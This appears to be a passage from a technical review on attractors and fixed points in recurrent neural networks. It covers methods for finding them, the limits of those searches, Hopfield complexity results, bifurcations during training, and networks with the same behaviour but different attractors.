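| Unstable directions | Fixed points | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | one for each memory |
| 1 | 16 | saddles between memories |
| 4 | 2 | none that they could identify |

To test whether the network uses the saddles, they took one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and raised the strength of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse got stronger, the activity passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the new memory. The saddle therefore lies on the boundary that a pulse has to push the activity across.

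Only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, so 16 saddles are more than the task needs. Sussillo and Barak note that some pairs of attractors have more than one saddle between them, and that networks designed by hand to store eight patterns don't have these extra saddles.

### Exact solutions for ReLU networks

ReLU units are the threshold-linear units described earlier, so a network of them follows linear equations as long as no unit changes sign. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, use this property to find fixed points exactly. Their networks follow the map

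z[t+1] = A z[t] + W max(0, z[t]) + h

where A is a diagonal matrix, W contains the connections between units and h is constant. The signs of M units divide the state space into 2^M regions, and each region has its own linear rule z → Bz + h.

If I − B is invertible, solving z = Bz + h gives one candidate fixed point for the region, (I − B)⁻¹h. The candidate is a true fixed point if it lies in the region whose rule produced it. Otherwise it is "virtual", and the network has no fixed point in that region. If I − B has no inverse, the region has either no fixed point or a continuous set of them.

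Take two units that inhibit each other:

z₁ → 1 − 2 max(0, z₂)
z₂ → 1 − 2 max(0, z₁)

| Signs of z₁, z₂ in the region | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| + + | (⅓, ⅓) | true, unstable |
| + − | (1, −1) | true, stable |
| − + | (−1, 1) | true, stable |
| − − | (1, 1) | virtual |

The four regions cover the whole state space, so this network has exactly three fixed points. It also has a third attractor, a cycle that alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which a list of fixed points does not include. The cycle is stable because any state close to (1, 1) reaches exactly (1, 1) after two steps.

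The algorithm also looks for cycles of k steps by solving for k states in k regions at once. When Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the voltage of a spiking cortical neuron, the network's spiking was a stable cycle of 39 steps, which a search for fixed points alone would have missed.

With 20 units there are about a million regions, which a computer can check one by one. With 100 units there are about 10^30, too many to check this way, so the algorithm has to choose which regions to try. It starts in a random region and solves for the candidate. If the candidate is virtual, the algorithm moves to the region where the candidate lies and solves again. In the example, a search that starts in the − − region gets the candidate (1, 1), moves to the + + region and finds the fixed point (⅓, ⅓). After a set number of failures, the algorithm starts again from another random region.

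The heuristic was fast in tests. In two-unit networks, the number of combinations it tried before finding a cycle of length k grew roughly in proportion to k, whereas the number tried in an exhaustive search grows exponentially. Eisenmann and colleagues also built larger networks around a known fixed point. The number of regions the heuristic tried before reaching that point grew roughly as M² when the weights were of a size typical for trained networks, and only as log(log M) in the easiest networks. They used the algorithm mainly to study sudden jumps in error during training.

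Every fixed point that the algorithm reports is exact up to rounding error, so none of them is a ghost. But the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find them all. The search can cycle among virtual points without reaching a true one, and the speed tests measured the time to find one object, not the complete set. Enough random restarts would eventually hit every region, but in a network of M units it takes about 3 × 2^M restarts to hit a particular region with 95% probability. For 20 units that is about three million restarts, which is slower than checking all the regions in turn.

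Eisenmann and colleagues prove faster convergence for two classes of network. In both, the weights are so small that every update brings any two states closer together. Such a network has only one fixed point, and running the network would find it.

A search can find every fixed point when the network's connections have low rank, meaning that they depend on only a few patterns of activity. In a rank-two network, for example, all the fixed points lie on a plane. The thresholds of 100 ReLU units are 100 lines that divide this plane into at most 5,051 regions, so the search has to check at most 5,051 regions instead of about 10^30. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses this idea to find all 17 fixed points of one network. With the same number of matrix inversions, the heuristic search generally missed some of them. The complete search takes too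 much computation as the rank rises, and the heuristic could be faster in some cases.

### Transitions between the stable states

A list of attractors doesn't show how easily the network moves from one to another. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) adds some of this information for three-bit memory networks by pushing each network slightly away from every fixed point 100 times and recording where it went. The network always returned to stable points, but different pushes away from an unstable point led it to two or more nearby stable points.

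*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) describes a trained network as a graph. Its nodes are stable fixed points, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a push of limited size can move the state from the first into the second's basin of attraction. The smallest push that does this is the arrow's threshold. The graph is called an excitable network attractor. Without input, the state rests at one node, and large enough inputs can move it along the arrows.

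The threshold for moving a network from one attractor to another can differ greatly from the threshold for moving it back. In one two-unit example, it takes a push of 0.49 to move from the attractor near (−1, 1) to the one near (1, 1), but 1.39 to move back.

Inputs move the state of a large network in only a few directions, so most possible perturbations are irrelevant. Ceni and colleagues therefore measure how input pulses displace the state near each stable point and lay a grid of test states along the main directions of displacement. They run the network without input from every grid point and record where it settles. The distance from the stable point to the closest grid point that leads to another attractor is the threshold for that transition. Among the grid points that lead to a different attractor, they also calculate the share that leads to each one. The network is likely to make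 a transition with a low threshold and a large share.

They applied this to a network of 500 units trained to store two bits. The task needs four stable states, but one of the trained networks had six. Its average error was low, but it occasionally made a visible mistake. One mistake, an output of about (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1), occurred because the network had moved to an extra attractor, which could not have been identified from the error score alone.

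The graph also helped to explain why two networks with nearly the same small training error differed in robustness. One broke down when the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.08, the other only at 0.14. The less robust network had two arrows that the task does not require. Ceni and colleagues caution that the more robust one may also have such arrows, leading to basins too small for their grid to detect. A finer grid takes much more computation, since the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of directions.

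*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) traces the boundaries between basins of attraction in ReLU networks without using a grid, starting from unstable fixed points and cycles.

### Is the list complete?

A signed count, like the one for random tanh networks, can sometimes prove that a list of fixed points is incomplete. Each fixed point contributes +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. For any tanh network without input, the sum must be 1 if no Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue. The 26 fixed points listed for the three-bit memory give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so at least seven are missing.

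This does not undermine Sussillo and Barak's explanation of the network, because they were looking for points near its normal activity. But 26 is not the total number of fixed points, and the sum doesn't show whether any of the missing ones are attractors. The sum can also be correct when a search misses an attractor, if the search also misses a saddle with one unstable direction, because the two errors cancel.

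Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, try to find every fixed point by following a curve of states whose velocities all lie along one chosen line. Every fixed point meets this condition because its velocity is zero. But the states that meet it may form several separate curves, and a search along one curve misses the fixed points on the others.

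For attractors, the usual approach is to run the network from many random states, and here we can calculate what a search is likely to miss. Suppose that an attractor's basin fills a fraction v of the region from which we draw the starting states. A single start misses it with probability 1 − v, and n independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − v)^n. To bring this down to 5%, we need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − v) ≈ 3/v

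Finding a particular attractor with 95% probability takes 299 random starts if its basin fills 1% of the region, and about three million if it fills a millionth. Finding every attractor takes more starts. The ten uncoupled units from earlier have 1,024 attractors with equal basins. Finding a particular one with 95% probability takes about 3,000 starts, and finding all of them with the same probability takes about 10,000.

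A search may have missed attractors even when new starts no longer lead to new ones. A set of 100 random starts will miss a basin that fills 1% of the region more than a third of the time, and one that fills 0.1% about 90% of the time. If 299 fresh starts all lead to known attractors, we can be 95% confident that the unknown basins together fill less than 1% of the region, but this doesn't limit how many there are. The random networks with self-coupling can have more than 10^1,000 fixed points and still never settle from a random start.

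A basin can be wide and still have a tiny volume. In a network of 100 units, a basin with the same shape as the sampled region but 90% of its width fills 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, of the region's volume. It takes about 113,000 starts to have a 95% chance of finding that basin.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) reports finding no second basin in the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates an internal state many times before answering. Restarts from random states and from other images' states all led to the same fixed point, which makes a second large basin unlikely but can't exclude a small one. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the fixed points were well below 1 in magnitude, so these points are stable, but others could still exist. Proving uniqueness would require a bound on the Jacobian at every state.

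The sampling formula assumes that the starts cover the whole region of interest, but most searches for fixed points in trained networks start from activity recorded during the task. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) does this to find states related to the network's operation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 such starts, and *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used 1,000. The study of rhythm switching used six for each rhythm: the network's average activity and five states very close to it.

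Such starts are sensible for explaining how a network does its task, but poor for finding behaviour that the task never triggers. Suppose a task always keeps the single unit with w = 2 above 0.88. Every minimisation then ends at 1.915, so more starts of the same kind will never reveal the attractor at −1.915.

### What a fast algorithm can't guarantee

Floréen and Orponen proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Analyzing Hopfield Nets* that counting the stable states of a Hopfield network is #P-complete and that computing the size of a basin of attraction is NP-hard.

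NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in #P. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

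The proof for counting builds a network from the puzzle of dividing a list of positive whole numbers into two groups of equal size with equal sums. The network has one unit for each number and two extra units. If c is the sum of the list, the unit for the number a has weight c + a to one extra unit and −(c + a) to the other. All the number units inhibit each other with weight −1.

This network always has two stable states in which the extra units have opposite signs. In any other stable state both extra units are at +1, so their effects on the number units cancel. They both stay at +1 only if the number units at +1 and those at −1 form two groups of equal size with equal sums. (By convention, a unit that receives exactly zero input takes the value +1.)

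The list 1, 2, 3, 4 can be divided into two pairs with equal sums in only one way, 1 and 4 against 2 and 3. Either pair can be the one at +1, so this division adds two stable states and brings the total to four. The list 1, 2, 3, 8 has no such division, so its network has only two stable states. An algorithm that counted stable states quickly would therefore count these divisions quickly, and counting them is known to be #P-complete. With 40 numbers, there are about 138 billion ways to choose the first group of 20.

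The counting proof depends on weights with many digits, because the puzzle it uses is easy when the numbers are small. The proof for basins works even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Networks with asymmetric weights are no easier. Floréen and Orponen cite a proof that even deciding whether such a network has a stable state is NP-hard.

Approximating the count is also hard if the estimate must be accurate for every network. Floréen and Orponen show that deciding whether a symmetric network has at least three stable states is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP). A fast estimate always within 10% of the true number would distinguish two stable states from three, and so would answer that question.

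These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse, as the low-rank ReLU networks are. The results also do not rule out good estimates of the sizes of large basins. If a network settles quickly, 10,000 random starts are enough to estimate the share of states that lead to a given attractor to within about one percentage point, however many units the network has. The same starts do not give a comparable estimate of the number of attractors, because an attractor reached from one state in a billion adds as much to the count as one reached from half of them.

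## How does training change the number of attractors?

Training usually starts from a network with few attractors. If the initial random weights are small, the activity dies away to a single stable state. If they are large, a big network typically has one chaotic attractor and exponentially many unstable fixed points. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, but the number of attractors changes only at bifurcations, which are settings of the weights at which attractors appear, vanish or lose their stability.

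### Three kinds of bifurcation

The simplest example is the single unit dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x). Suppose that training slowly raises w from 0.5. The slope at x = 0 is w − 1, so zero is stable while w is below 1 and unstable once w is above 1. To find where the activity goes instead, we can use tanh(x) ≈ x − x³/3, which holds for small x:

dx/dt ≈ (w − 1)x − (w/3)x³

The fixed points are 0 and ±√(3(w − 1)/w). The last two exist only when w is above 1, and are at about ±0.17 for w = 1.01 and ±0.55 for w = 1.1. The slope at both is about −2(w − 1), which is negative, so both are stable, and the number of attractors has gone from one to two. This change is called a pitchfork bifurcation because a graph of the fixed points against w looks like a fork with three prongs.

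A pitchfork requires symmetry between positive and negative activity. More often, attractors appear through a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable fixed point form together. This is how the unit with w = 2 regains its lower attractor when its constant input falls below 0.533. In a third kind of bifurcation, a fixed point loses its stability and a stable cycle forms around it, so the network starts to oscillate but the number of attractors stays the same.

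### A Hopfield network while it learns

*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* follows these events in a network of 81 graded units with symmetric weights that start close to zero. The network receives six random patterns in rotation, each for 12 time units, while a Hebbian rule continuously adjusts the weights. To find the attractors at a given moment, the researchers freeze the weights and switch off the input.

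| Learning time | Attractors | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the resting state |
| 6.5 | 2 | pitchfork at the resting state |
| 22.9 | 4 | two saddle-node bifurcations |
| 35.9 | 8 | four saddle-node bifurcations |
| 200 | 2 | |
| 500 | 6 | |
| 6,000 | 8 | end of training |

The number of attractors reached eight before the fourth pattern was presented, then fell to two. The counts at 200 and 500 come from runs that started at the patterns, near them and at 1,000 random states, so they could miss attractors with very small basins.

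Five of the eight final attractors were true memories, meaning that at least one training pattern led to them. Two patterns led to the same attractor, so the network could not tell them apart. The other three attractors were spurious. When the researchers repeated the training with a different set of six random patterns, each pattern led to its own attractor. The result therefore depends on the particular patterns as well as on how many there are.

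The network's symmetry helps explain the spurious memories. Every saddle-node bifurcation has a mirror image, so a single training pattern that creates an attractor also creates its negative at the same time.

The same bifurcations in reverse destroy memories. At time 509, two attractors merged with saddles and vanished. By time 2,000, the network had lost its separate memory of one pattern, although it was still training on the same six patterns. At time 6,000, the researchers switched to six new patterns. An old memory and its mirror image vanished at time 6,065, before the first round of new patterns was complete.

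### Bifurcations and jumps in the loss

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which, unlike Hebbian learning, minimises a loss. It calculates how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Bifurcations can disrupt this process because, at a bifurcation, a tiny change in the weights can have a very large effect on the network's behaviour, or none at all.

Eisenmann and colleagues proved this for several bifurcations in ReLU networks. In a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, a stable fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, and they showed that the loss gradient then becomes infinite for every starting state in the basin. A single linear unit, z → az + 1, shows why. Its attractor is at 1/(1 − a), which changes with a at a rate of 1/(1 − a)². As a rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the attractor moves from 10 to 100 and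 the rate grows from 100 to 10,000, so an ordinary training step can move the weights much too far.

In a border-collision bifurcation, a fixed point or cycle reaches the boundary between two linear regions, where it vanishes or changes its behaviour. The gradient falls to zero at this bifurcation, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. The gradient also falls to zero at a degenerate flip bifurcation, where an eigenvalue of a fixed point reaches −1, because this bifurcation always coincides with a border collision of a two-step cycle.

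Eisenmann and colleagues also observed such events in practice. In a toy example with two trainable parameters, the loss jumped as soon as training crossed a bifurcation curve. In the network they trained on recordings of a cortical neuron, a degenerate transcritical bifurcation caused one large jump in the loss. Just before the bifurcation, the network produced realistic spikes. At the bifurcation, its activity diverged towards minus infinity, and the network lost what it had learned.

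Generalised teacher forcing prevents some of these jumps. At each step of training, it replaces the network's state with a weighted average of that state, with weight 1 − α, and a state inferred from the data, with weight α. This multiplies the influence of each state on the next by 1 − α. Let r be the combined size (norm) of the network's weight matrices. If r is above 1, choosing α above 1 − 1/r makes (1 − α)r less than 1, so no eigenvalue can reach 1. This prevents the degenerate transcritical bifurcation and keeps the gradient from becoming infinite. For r = 1.25, any α above 0.2 is enough.

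In a test with a 10-unit network learning a cycle, teacher forcing with α = 0.1 removed several sharp jumps in the loss. But the factor 1 − α applies only while the data keep correcting the network, not when the network runs on its own, so teacher forcing does not limit the number of attractors in the trained network.

### Memory tasks that need more attractors

Some bifurcations reduce the loss. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) found that most common recurrent networks start with one stable equilibrium and learn long-memory tasks only once they gain more. The single unit shows why this is difficult. At w = 0.9, small activity decays at least as fast as e^(−0.1t), so less than 0.005% of it is left after 100 time units. The final output then hardly depends on the original input,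 and the gradient is too small to guide training. Above w = 1, the unit can store the sign of an input indefinitely.

Lambrechts and colleagues counted attractors during training. They ran the network from states it had reached while processing its usual inputs, held the input constant for a fixed number of steps and counted the different end states. The loss fell as this count rose.

Because this correlation doesn't show that extra attractors help, the researchers adjusted some networks to have as many reachable attractors as possible before the main training. This "warm-up" greatly improved learning on long-memory tasks, although it sometimes made the outputs less precise. Warming up only part of the network kept most of the benefit without reducing precision.

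The measure can overcount attractors, because it counts states that are still drifting slowly when the run ends as separate attractors. One of the tasks was to remember an arbitrary number, which a network could do with many slow states instead of many attractors.

In other tasks, the number of attractors rises to match the number of states the network has to distinguish. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) trained 32-unit networks to switch between two output states according to time-dependent rules. In one task, the correct response depended on how long ago the last real symbol had arrived, and a "null" symbol filled the gaps. When the input was held at the null symbol, each network began with one stable fixed point. A second appeared after about 89 training steps, out of an average of 452, just as performance began to improve.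 The three-bit memory network likewise has one attractor for each of its eight memories.

The other task required the networks to infer the time of day, where a day lasted ten steps. At first, there was one stable fixed point when either input symbol was held constant. As training went on, the activity spiralled into it more and more slowly, until the fixed point became unstable and the activity settled into a cycle of about ten steps. Each symbol still had one attractor, but it was now a cycle that the network could use to keep time.

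On average over 15 runs, accuracy on the time-dependent symbol passed 75% at about the point where the fixed points lost stability. The same pattern appeared in one network trained on longer sequences. Its accuracy rose as its fixed points became unstable, fell as they became stable again, and rose as they lost stability a second time.

A few of these networks also gained fixed points during training and lost them before it ended. These fixed points appeared only under the null input, which the time-of-day task never used, so they had no role in the task. Counting fixed points only before and after training would miss them. The loss wouldn't reveal them either, since training never tested the network's response to that input. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* criticises earlier work for identifying bifurcations from sudden changes in the loss, and this result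 supports that criticism.

### Learning without new attractors

Some tasks require the network to avoid attractors. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied a task in which the output must switch from 0 to 1 after a delay T. Their simplest model has one variable and one trainable number, r:

dκ/dt = r + κ²

When r is negative, there are two fixed points, one of them stable. When r is positive, there are none, but the state moves slowly past zero if r is small. Starting from κ = 0, it escapes after time π/(2√r). For a delay of 100 time units, training must bring r down to about 0.00025.

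If a training step overshoots and makes r negative, the state settles at the stable fixed point and the output never switches. The gradient can then vanish, and training gets stuck. In this task, the failed solution has an attractor near the starting state, where the correct solution has no fixed points. Longer delays also require smaller learning rates, because the correct value of r is proportional to 1/T², where T is the delay.

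Even for memory tasks, the mechanism a network learns depends on details of the training. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) examined more than 35,000 trained networks and found that they held information over a delay mainly through slow points or limit cycles. Adding a period after the network's response could change which was more common.

### From chaos to a stable state

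In networks with large initial weights, training must instead suppress chaotic activity. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) uses dynamical mean-field theory to follow a random tanh network as it learns to produce a constant output. Learning slowly adjusts only the output weights, while the weights between units stay fixed. The output feeds back to every unit through fixed random connections.

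As the output grows, the feedback pushes units towards the flat ends of the tanh curve. The disc of eigenvalues therefore shrinks, and chaos ends when its radius reaches 1, as in an untrained random network. For g = 1.3, this happens when the output reaches 20% of its target, whatever the learning rate. Vaidya compared the theory with 33 simulations of 5,000-unit networks. The networks started to learn after different delays, but the simulations agreed well with the theory once Vaidya aligned them to remove this difference.

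The theory tracks correlations in the activity and does not count fixed points. Other results let us estimate how their number changes, because a slowly changing output fed back to the units acts like a constant random input. Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, note that a network with g above 1 has a unique stable fixed point once this feedback is strong enough. Under constant input, many unstable fixed points can exist without chaos, so as the feedback grows, the chaos probably ends first and the unstable fixed points disappear later.

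The total number of fixed points would fall enormously, but the number of attractors would not. A stable fixed point replaces the one chaotic attractor. If this point is still stable when the weights are frozen, its negative is stable too, because the equations are symmetric. The trained network would then have at least two attractors, although the task requires only one.

Training only the output weights also restricts where new fixed points can appear. Schuessler and colleagues showed that with one feedback signal, these points all lie on a single curve, so many of them are very similar. They suggest that this may cause a network to forget earlier fixed points when it learns several one after another.

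### Autoencoders that store their training data

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. If we repeatedly feed its output back in, the resulting loop can have attractors. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019), Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 small images until its error was below 10⁻⁸. An image that the network copies perfectly is a fixed point of the loop, but the loss does not reward stability. Every eigenvalue of the Jacobian was still below 1 in magnitude at all 500 images, so each image was an attractor.

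Accurate copying alone can't explain why training examples become attractors. A network that returns every input unchanged has zero error, but it never pulls a damaged image back towards the original. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that even a simple network can copy an example in infinitely many ways that don't make it an attractor. The training procedure must therefore favour solutions that make the examples attractors.

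A proof shows how training can make an example an attractor in a network with one hidden layer, a single training example and specially chosen initial weights. After training, the largest eigenvalue of the network's Jacobian at the example is vφ′(v)/φ(v), where φ is the activation function and v is the input to each hidden unit. With two sigmoid units whose initial weights correspond to v = 1, training ends at v ≈ 0.93. The eigenvalue is then about 0.26, which is below 1, so the example is an attractor. There is no such proof for networks trained on many examples.

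The researchers started the 500-image network from 40,000 new images and 20,000 samples of random noise, and found no other attractors. Half of the noise samples were drawn uniformly. Since none of those 10,000 led to a new attractor, we can be 95% confident that the basins of any unknown attractors fill less than 0.03% of the region sampled. Some of the other autoencoders did have spurious attractors.

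The number of attractors depends on the task as well as the data. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to turn each of 389 cartoon frames into the next, it stored the whole sequence as one stable cycle instead of 389 fixed points. In another comparison, a network with 31 layers stored 99 of 100 handwritten digits as separate attractors, while one with a single hidden layer of the same width stored all 100 as one cycle.

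More training data can also turn separate attractors into a continuous set, as in Pham's diffusion model. The autoencoder result therefore may not apply to networks trained on more data than they can memorise.

### Does training simplify the state space?

There is no general rule that training reduces the number of attractors:

| Training | Attractors at the start | Attractors at the end |
|---|---|---|
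| Six patterns, Hebbian learning | 1 | 8 |
| Time since last symbol, null input | 1 | 2 |
| Time of day, constant symbol | 1 fixed point | 1 cycle |
| Constant output, chaotic start | 1 chaotic attractor | at least 1 stable fixed point |
| Copying 500 images | not counted | at least 500 |

The number of attractors rises when a task needs several lasting states, and can stay the same when it needs a rhythm or a steady output. The clearest falls occur when a network forgets, as in the learning Hopfield network. Training seems to simplify networks that start out chaotic, but it does this by removing chaos and unstable fixed points, not attractors.

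None of these studies counted attractors exhaustively both before and after training. This would be possible for fixed points in small ReLU networks, because a computer can check every linear region of a 20-unit network, which has about a million. Researchers could train 20 such networks on a task, some starting with small weights and others with weights that produce chaotic activity, and count the fixed points and their unstable directions at 100 stages of training. This would take about 10^13 arithmetic operations, or a few hours on an ordinary computer.

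The count should cover every input that the task uses, as well as zero input. Repeating it with the trained weights shuffled would show whether a change came from what the network had learned or only from the size of its weights. Cycles would be harder to count completely, since even two-step cycles involve about 10^12 pairs of regions at every stage. The researchers would still have to rely on runs from random states to count cycles and chaotic attractors.

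## Do networks that behave alike have the same number of attractors?

Networks that behave alike can have different numbers of attractors. On some standard tasks, ordinary training from different random weights produces the same arrangement of fixed points nearly every time. But researchers who search for alternatives have found networks that do the same task just as accurately with a larger or smaller number of stable fixed points, or with none.

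### The evidence for a common number

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They made 96 designs by combining four architectures (one plain and three with gates), two activation functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each design 30 times from different random weights.

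In the first task, the three-bit memory, a representative network had eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, with saddles between them. In the second task, the network had to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. For each frequency there was one slightly unstable fixed point, in the middle of the cycle. The third task was to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. Networks of every architecture kept the running total on an approximate line of fixed points.

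The activity patterns varied much more than the fixed points did. The researchers compared two networks by looking for linear combinations of units whose activity matched. How well they matched depended heavily on the architecture and activation function. In the adding task, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks.

To compare the fixed points, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each three-bit network into a graph of its fixed points and the transitions between them. The graphs were very similar across architectures. However, the method only works for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the networks that did not have the most common number. More than 90% of the networks did have that number, which is strong evidence for a common solution, but the comparison left out the networks that differed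 most clearly. The researchers also counted slow points as fixed points, so two networks with the same total could still have different numbers of attractors.

Networks that behave alike may differ less in their number of attractors than in their number of saddles. A network that treated the three bits independently, like three uncoupled two-state units, would have 27 fixed points: 8 stable points at the corners of a cube, 12 saddles on its edges, 6 saddles on its faces and an unstable point at its centre. Their signed count is 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1, as it must be for a complete list. Sussillo and Barak's network also had 8 stable points, but a different set of saddles.

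The initial weights matter little for some tasks. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained ten ordinary networks at each of four initial gains, from 0.01 to 1.5. In the adding task, all 40 networks learned lines of fixed points, including those whose initial gain was high enough to produce chaos.

### Tasks with several common solutions

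Networks trained in the same way on the same task can end up with different attractors. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 10,000 two-unit tanh networks to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in 10 time units. Some settled at a stable fixed point near the target. Others reached the target on a limit cycle, or passed through it on the way back to rest at zero. The loss did not distinguish between these solutions because it depended only on the state at time 10. By symmetry, a network that settles near the target has at least two attractors, the stable point and its negative, while one that returns to zero may have only one.

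Larger networks showed similar variety when 400 plain networks were trained with identical settings on each of three further tasks. In one task, the network had to compare the heights of two pulses separated by a delay. One network remembered the first pulse with approximate fixed points and another with limit cycles. Both did well on trials like those used in training. The second network's output oscillated only when the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training.

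Turner and colleagues classified all the networks by simulating each one for much longer than its trials lasted, merging the trajectories that converged, and simplifying the result into a small graph. The four most common graphs covered 93% of the networks that had to reproduce a time interval. In the pulse-comparison task, it took eight graphs to cover 69%. The graphs also depended on the architecture. In the interval task, the most common graph among networks with one kind of gate did not occur in any of the 400 plain networks.

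When they trained networks on the adding task, every network formed an approximate line of fixed points, in agreement with Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They suggest that the solutions varied less because the loss for the adding task requires an informative output at every moment, whereas the loss for the tasks with varied solutions requires one only at the end of a trial. This plausibly explains what training tends to find, but even specifying the output at every moment does not determine the number of attractors.

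### Changing the weights without changing the outputs

Networks that behave alike can have different numbers of attractors. Suppose a network contains a unit connected only to itself, with weight w. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 gives the unit two stable states instead of one. This doubles the network's number of attractors without changing its output for any input.

Idle units are a trivial case because they play no part in the task. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed the attractors that hold the memories. They trained 64-unit tanh networks on the three-bit task, which gave the usual eight stable fixed points, and then moved the weights in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

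To find these directions, they define a loss that measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original network. It is half the average squared difference between the two sets of outputs on a fixed set of inputs. This loss is zero at the original weights and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero. A small weight change δ raises it by about

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. The outputs change quickly along eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues and hardly at all along those with eigenvalues near zero, which are the flat directions. In these networks, about 4,418 of the 4,611 directions had eigenvalues below a thousandth of the largest.

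The search then repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a small step along a flat direction, chosen at random at the start.
2. Take 12 steps of gradient descent on the output-matching loss, to bring the outputs back towards the original ones.
3. If the error on the task exceeds 0.01, undo the move and halve the step size.
4. After every 20 accepted moves, or after a rejected one, recompute the flat directions and adjust the direction of travel to fit them.

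A network with two weights, a and b, shows why the outputs need correcting. Its output for an input x is abx, and both weights start at 1. Along the flat direction, a rises and b falls by the same amount. A step to a = 1.1 and b = 0.9 gives a product of 0.99, so the output is off by 1%. Gradient descent brings the product back to 1, and the next step starts from there. Repeating this can take the weights as far as a = 10 and b = 0.1, where the network still computes the same function.

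Huang and colleagues can also steer the search to increase a chosen quantity, such as the difference from the original network's dynamics. They follow the quantity's gradient while suppressing the components that would change the outputs. They have also applied the method to image classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents.

### Eight memories without eight fixed points

After 600 unsteered steps, the memory network's eight fixed points had disappeared. Without input, its activity kept drifting but stayed within one of eight separate regions, one for each memory. The three outputs remained steady because most of the drift was in directions that do not affect them. The network's accuracy was above 0.999, as it was for all 131 networks in the comparison.

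The network may still have attractors even though it lost the fixed points. If the activity never leaves a region even after small disturbances, that region must contain at least one attractor, such as a cycle or a chaotic attractor. The number of stable fixed points may therefore have fallen from eight to zero while the number of attractors stayed at eight or rose. Simulations of limited length can't settle this, because the activity might leave the region after the simulation ends.

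In another experiment, Huang and colleagues alternated steered searches with training new networks from scratch, each time penalising dynamics similar to those already found. This produced a chain of eight networks, all of which stored the bits with an accuracy above 0.999. The first had eight stable fixed points, the second had only a few, two of the retrained networks had none, and a network from the last round had more than eight.

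A third search maximized the number of removable units, and the network still performed perfectly after the researchers cut it from 64 units to 11. Putting back the other 53 as idle units, each with a self-connection of 2, would multiply the number of attractors by 2^53, or about nine quadrillion, without changing the outputs.

Independently trained networks cover little of this range. Huang and colleagues found that activity in 50 such networks was nearly identical compared with the variety their searches produced. When they resumed ordinary training of the steered networks for 8,000 steps, the networks kept their unusual properties and did not move back towards the original. Gradient descent from random weights therefore seems to produce eight fixed points so often because of where it starts and the path it takes, even though other solutions exist.

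### Where the alternatives fail

The networks were equally accurate on ordinary trials but differed in robustness. The network steered towards different activity patterns recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its state. The one steered towards different dynamics gradually lost its memories during long periods without input. Huang and colleagues do not report either weakness for the unsteered network with drifting memories, but its accuracy fell when the input pulses were stronger than in training. This network and the one steered towards different dynamics also handled weak pulses less well than the original network.

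The training task allowed such weaknesses because it rarely tested long memories. Each bit had a 30% chance of receiving a pulse at every step, so the chance of a gap of at least 20 steps was 0.7^20, or 0.08%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a pulse probability of 5%, which raises the chance of such a gap to about 36%. Short gaps make it easier for a network to do the task without fixed points, but they do not by themselves make training produce such networks. The original networks of Huang and colleagues were also trained with short gaps, and they had fixed points.

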